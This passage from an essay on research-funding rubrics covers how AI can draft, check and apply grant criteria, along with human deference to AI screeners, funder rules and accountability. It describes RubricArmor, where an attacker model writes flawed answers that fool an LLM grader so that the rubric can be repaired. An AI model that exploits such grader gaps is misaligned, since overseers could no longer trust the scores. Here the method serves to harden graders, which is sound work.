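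In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, by Goel and colleagues, machine-learning experts also checked machine-extracted rubrics for research plans and approved 84% of them. This is good evidence that most of the criteria were reasonable, but weaker evidence that the rubrics were complete, because someone reading ten sensible criteria may not notice that an eleventh is missing.

### Attacking a rubric to repair it

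One way to find a missing criterion is to look for bad work that gets full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this search for rubrics that grade language models' answers. Their system, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect.
2. A second model grades the answer against the rubric. If it gets full marks, a third model checks that the defect is real and that it substantially lowers the answer's quality.
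3. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system keeps the new version only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if several in a row produce no accepted change. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

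The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair known to be better. Rubrics that a model drafted directly picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for RubricArmor's rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Writing out the flawed answers helped a good deal. A version that looked for weaknesses in the rubric without this step reached only 71.7%.

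A funder could attack its own rubric in the same way. The attacker would probably soon write something like proposal C, which had an unworkable method and top marks for everything else, and the repaired rubric would reject any proposal with such a flaw. But A and B are both sound proposals, so preferring one to the other is not a defect an attack could expose. RubricArmor also weights every criterion equally, which is itself a choice, and under those weights B beats A by 4.25 to 3.50.

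The attack also depends on what the quality judge counts as a serious defect. A false statement about Paris is fairly clearly one, but for a research proposal, the funder has to decide whether a 50% risk of failure is a defect or a consequence of ambition.

People don't always know what criteria they want before they start grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied developers using a tool that helped them write criteria for grading the output of language models. The developers needed criteria in order to grade, but they changed their minds about the criteria as they graded, which the researchers called "criteria drift". The finding is about people, so it is still relevant even though the models of 2024 are obsolete. A funder should therefore expect to revise its rubric after trying it on real proposals. It should use proposals from past rounds, because revising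 the rubric after the deadline would let officials fit it to the applicants they prefer.

### Drafting, checking and authorising

Rubric design includes several jobs, and people and machines are suited to different ones.

| Job | Example | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Suggest a criterion for public datasets | A person or a machine |
| Checking | Plant flaws in old proposals and see whether their scores fall | Mostly a machine, with experts confirming the flaws |
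| Authorising | Decide that a public dataset is worth 20% of the score, and accept who loses as a result | A person with authority over the money |

Someone has to authorise a rubric before anyone can check it, because a check needs a stated aim to test against. For example, a drop in scores when someone removes A's dataset counts as a pass only if the funder has already decided that datasets matter.

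A funder could also try to hand the authorising to a model, by telling it to choose whatever weights best predict citations after five years and adopting the result automatically. Whoever picked citations as the goal would then have made the value judgement, probably without noticing how much it covered. The weights might penalise careful studies that find no effect, and the applicants who lost would be entitled to ask that person why.

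### When people are the weak point

People often write and apply rubrics badly, which is a serious objection to leaving the work with them. Innovate UK's assessors had ten criteria and in effect recorded a single judgement ten times. The Croatian commission found that reviewers' average scores sometimes differed by six points or more, even after the foundation had asked them to reconcile their views. It also described cases where two reviewers gave a proposal 5 for a criterion and a third gave it 2, which was enough to get the proposal rejected.

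If a machine's draft covers more of the funder's aim, or withstands more attempts to break it, applicants gain nothing from a worse rubric that a person wrote unaided. The objection therefore defeats the case for human drafting. It also supports more machine checking, since a model can test a rubric on thousands of awkward cases and a committee might manage ten, but it does not show that a machine should choose that aim.

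A harder objection is that human authority over the rubric may be only nominal. An official who approves whatever the model drafts, after reading the model's own explanation of why the draft is good, has signed the rubric without judging it independently.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests this danger is real. Working with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-impact ventures, the researchers had 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, make 3,002 decisions on 48 applications to a global health competition. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the application, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

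Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to side with the model's recommendation, and the effect was strongest when the model recommended rejection. An earlier, 2024 version of the paper reported that on subjective criteria, screeners followed a recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it, as judged against in-depth expert evaluations. The written reasons made screeners more compliant but did not further improve their decisions.

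MIT Solve drew more reassuring lessons from its use of AI. *The Future of Grant-Making*, by Wagh and Hanna, reports that the AI was most reliable at checking basic eligibility and fit with the funder's priorities. Less experienced reviewers became more consistent with its help, while experienced reviewers used it more selectively. Individual reviews did not get much faster. Wagh and Hanna recommend letting AI screen for objective criteria and leaving people to judge potential impact, innovation and an organisation's capacity. This division is sensible, but the gain in consistency does not show that reviews became more accurate, because reviewers who all follow the same AI will agree with one another even when it is wrong.

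Frequent overruling doesn't prove that reviewers are judging independently either. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes a foundation whose algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications as having little chance of success. Two human reviewers checked the flagged applications and reinstated 46, or 38%. Suppose 30 of the 122 deserved a full review. Reviewers who picked 46 at random would have reinstated about 11 of those 30, while careful reviewers might have reinstated 28. In both cases, they would have overruled the algorithms 38% of the time.

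To measure deference, a funder needs some cases where it already knows the right answer. It could mix in a few strong applications that have been wrongly flagged and count how many the checkers rescue. It could test whoever approves the rubric in a similar way, by deleting an important criterion from the machine's draft or adding a silly one, and seeing whether the official notices. Officials should probably also write down their aims and rough weights before they see a draft, so that they can compare it with an independent judgement.

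### Europe's ban on delegation

The European Research Council addresses deference to AI by banning AI assessments and summaries. Its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (March 2026), base the ban on a principle of "non-delegation", which binds both panel members and outside reviewers.

Reviewers may not use AI to judge the method or novelty of a proposal, even if the model runs on their own computer and no data leave it. They also may not have AI draft a review for them to edit, or check a finished review for missing points. They may use it to polish or translate their own text and to look up background on the topic. With a secure tool, they may also have it expand bullet points into paragraphs, provided it adds no new judgement.

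The rule makes it clear who answers for an assessment, but it also keeps ERC reviewers from using AI reports like those at Stanford Impact Labs, which included considerations that human reviewers had not flagged. The rule covers how reviewers apply the criteria but not whether the criteria are any good, so a panel that never uses a language model can still mark down novel work.

### CRANE's missing reviewer

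CRANE's call for cyber-security projects shows what happens when a promise of human accountability covers only part of the process. The CRANE call of June 2026 offered up to about £580,000, with a maximum of £50,000 per project, which is enough for about a dozen awards of the largest size. It listed seven criteria:

- fit to the call
- research quality and novelty
- importance of the threat or challenge
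- deliverability
- outputs, translation and legacy
- value for money
- responsible research

The call did not assign weights to its criteria. It welcomed "speculative and adventurous proposals" and also asked for a realistic plan, team and timescale, so the balance between a project like A and one like B depended on the person or machine applying the criteria. Some of the call's other rules were clearly value judgments. For instance, the panel could break a tie in favour of early-career researchers, a preference it could not have derived from the tied proposals.

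Applicants had notice that CRANE might use AI, because the call mentioned it and CRANE (2026) repeated it in slides for an online event. But the call also made reviewers accountable for their reviews and left the final ranking to panel members. Times Higher Education reported on 25 September that AI rejected half of the proposals. Those proposals had no reviewer to hold accountable and were eliminated before the panel could rank them.

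The seven criteria in the call were for "reviewers and panel members". The call did not specify which of them an AI tool would apply or how, who had approved them, or how an applicant could appeal. CRANE's slides list a leadership team, a community advisory board, an independent steering group and an advisory board of early-career researchers, but do not give any of them responsibility for the criteria, so an applicant who wanted to question the rule would have had to guess whom to contact.

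The tool's selections may have been sound, and CRANE's reassessment could show whether they were. But redoing the review takes time. According to Times Higher Education, CRANE had committed to the reassessment by 5 October, and the winning projects were due to start between October and December. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and did not mention the AI triage or the reassessment. CRANE promised in the call to keep a record of its decision-making until 2030, so it could still publish the instructions given to the tool.

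UKRI, which supports the network, has been more cautious in its own competitions. From October 2026 it plans to test an initial triage in which UKRI staff could reject applications without sending them to reviewers, but its work on AI assessment starts with past applications. It is also giving programme directors and the officials who lead each funding opportunity more freedom to choose an assessment approach that suits the opportunity's aims. An official who chooses the approach could reasonably be made to answer for the rubric. The planned trial of weighted criteria would also help, because applicants could question specific published weights.

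### Estonia's unanswered question

In Estonia the argument about responsibility began before any AI score could affect an award. When the Estonian Research Council announced its trial, Mari Moora, the vice-rector for research at the University of Tartu, responded with questions that ERR News published. She pointed out that human experts are personally responsible for their assessments. They must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and they risk their reputations if they behave badly. She asked how an applicant could challenge a decision influenced by an AI assessment, and how anyone would establish that the assessment contained an error of judgement.

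Moora also complained that the council had not explained what task the AI would perform or what criteria the council would use to judge the experiment. The second complaint is strong, because a funder that defines success after seeing the results can find some measure on which almost any system does well.

Tõnnisson, the council's director, answered that the trial uses only projects that had already been evaluated and whose leaders had asked their teams and heard no objections. The models run in closed environments. The council had considered an in-house system but found that tools developed specifically for Estonia did considerably worse. Tõnnisson expects the trial to show which criteria AI handles badly and whether it favours familiar ideas over original ones.

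This is a good answer about the trial, where no one can lose a grant. Comparing scores can't settle the question about appeals, because an applicant would have nobody to challenge even if the scorer matched the experts perfectly. The council would have to name a person or body for applicants to challenge before it used AI in a live competition.

### What taking responsibility involves

A funder that lets machines help with its rubric can still give applicants someone to hold responsible. To do that, it needs to name an owner for the rubric, give a written rationale, publish test results, allow appeals against the rubric itself, and set a date for reviewing it.

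The rubric's owner should be one official with the power to change the weights and stop the scoring. Committees can advise that official. An owner without those powers would take the blame for problems they could not fix.

The rationale states the funder's aim, the reason for each weight, and what the funder gives up. For the rubric that ranked B first, it might read: "This programme must produce usable results within two years, so we give feasibility 25%. We accept that we will turn down some projects that could have achieved more." A reader can then compare the reasons with the weights. If the rationale claimed that importance came first, anyone could object that feasibility and clarity together count for 40% and importance for 30%.

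The reported test results should include the bad ones. If paired edits show that the scorer misses two out of three fatal flaws, applicants need to know, and so do panel members who might otherwise trust a high mark for method.

An appeal has to separate different kinds of complaint, because they call for different remedies. A's team might make any of these:

| Complaint | Who can settle it | Remedy |
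|---|---|---|
| The scorer misread our budget | The appeals body | Score A again |
| The rubric ignores our dataset, although the funder's stated aim includes lasting benefits for other researchers | The appeals body, with the owner | Add the criterion and score every proposal again |
| The funder should take more risk | The owner and whoever sets the funder's policy | Reconsider the weights for the next round |

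Most appeals systems are built for complaints like the one about the budget. The complaint about the dataset is harder, because upholding it changes the result for other people. If the new criterion put A ahead, B's team could fairly object that it wrote its proposal for the announced rubric. A small reserve of money would let the funder support both. Complaints about the aim should normally affect only later rounds, because otherwise any losing applicant could reopen the competition by proposing different weights.

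The Croatian commission shows that an appeals body can look beyond single cases. After hearing this year's complaints, it proposed that reviewers whose marks on any one criterion differ by three points or more should have to try to reconcile them. If they kept their marks, the foundation would have to obtain another review. The commission also wants applicants to be told when a reconciliation has taken place and how it ended. It can only recommend these changes, since the foundation's board sets the terms of each competition, but its recommendations are public, so people will be able to see if the board ignores them.

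A review date matters because a rubric can get worse even if its wording stays the same. Clear prose became weaker evidence of careful thinking once language models could write it, and a new version of the scoring model may apply an old criterion differently. A year is a reasonable maximum between reviews, with an earlier review if the funder changes the model.

Secure hardware can help to keep the rationale, the test report and the owner's approval in order. The funder can add a hash of each to the manifest that already contains the hash of the rubric. Anyone with copies can then confirm that the documents belong to that rubric, existed before the scoring began and have not been altered since. The owner can sign the approval with a private key.

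The signed record ties the claim to a date and a name, so if the test later turns out to be invented, the owner can't deny having approved the report. The signatures don't show that the documents are true, because the owner can sign a file without reading it, and a report of a test that nobody ran would get the same valid signature as an honest one.
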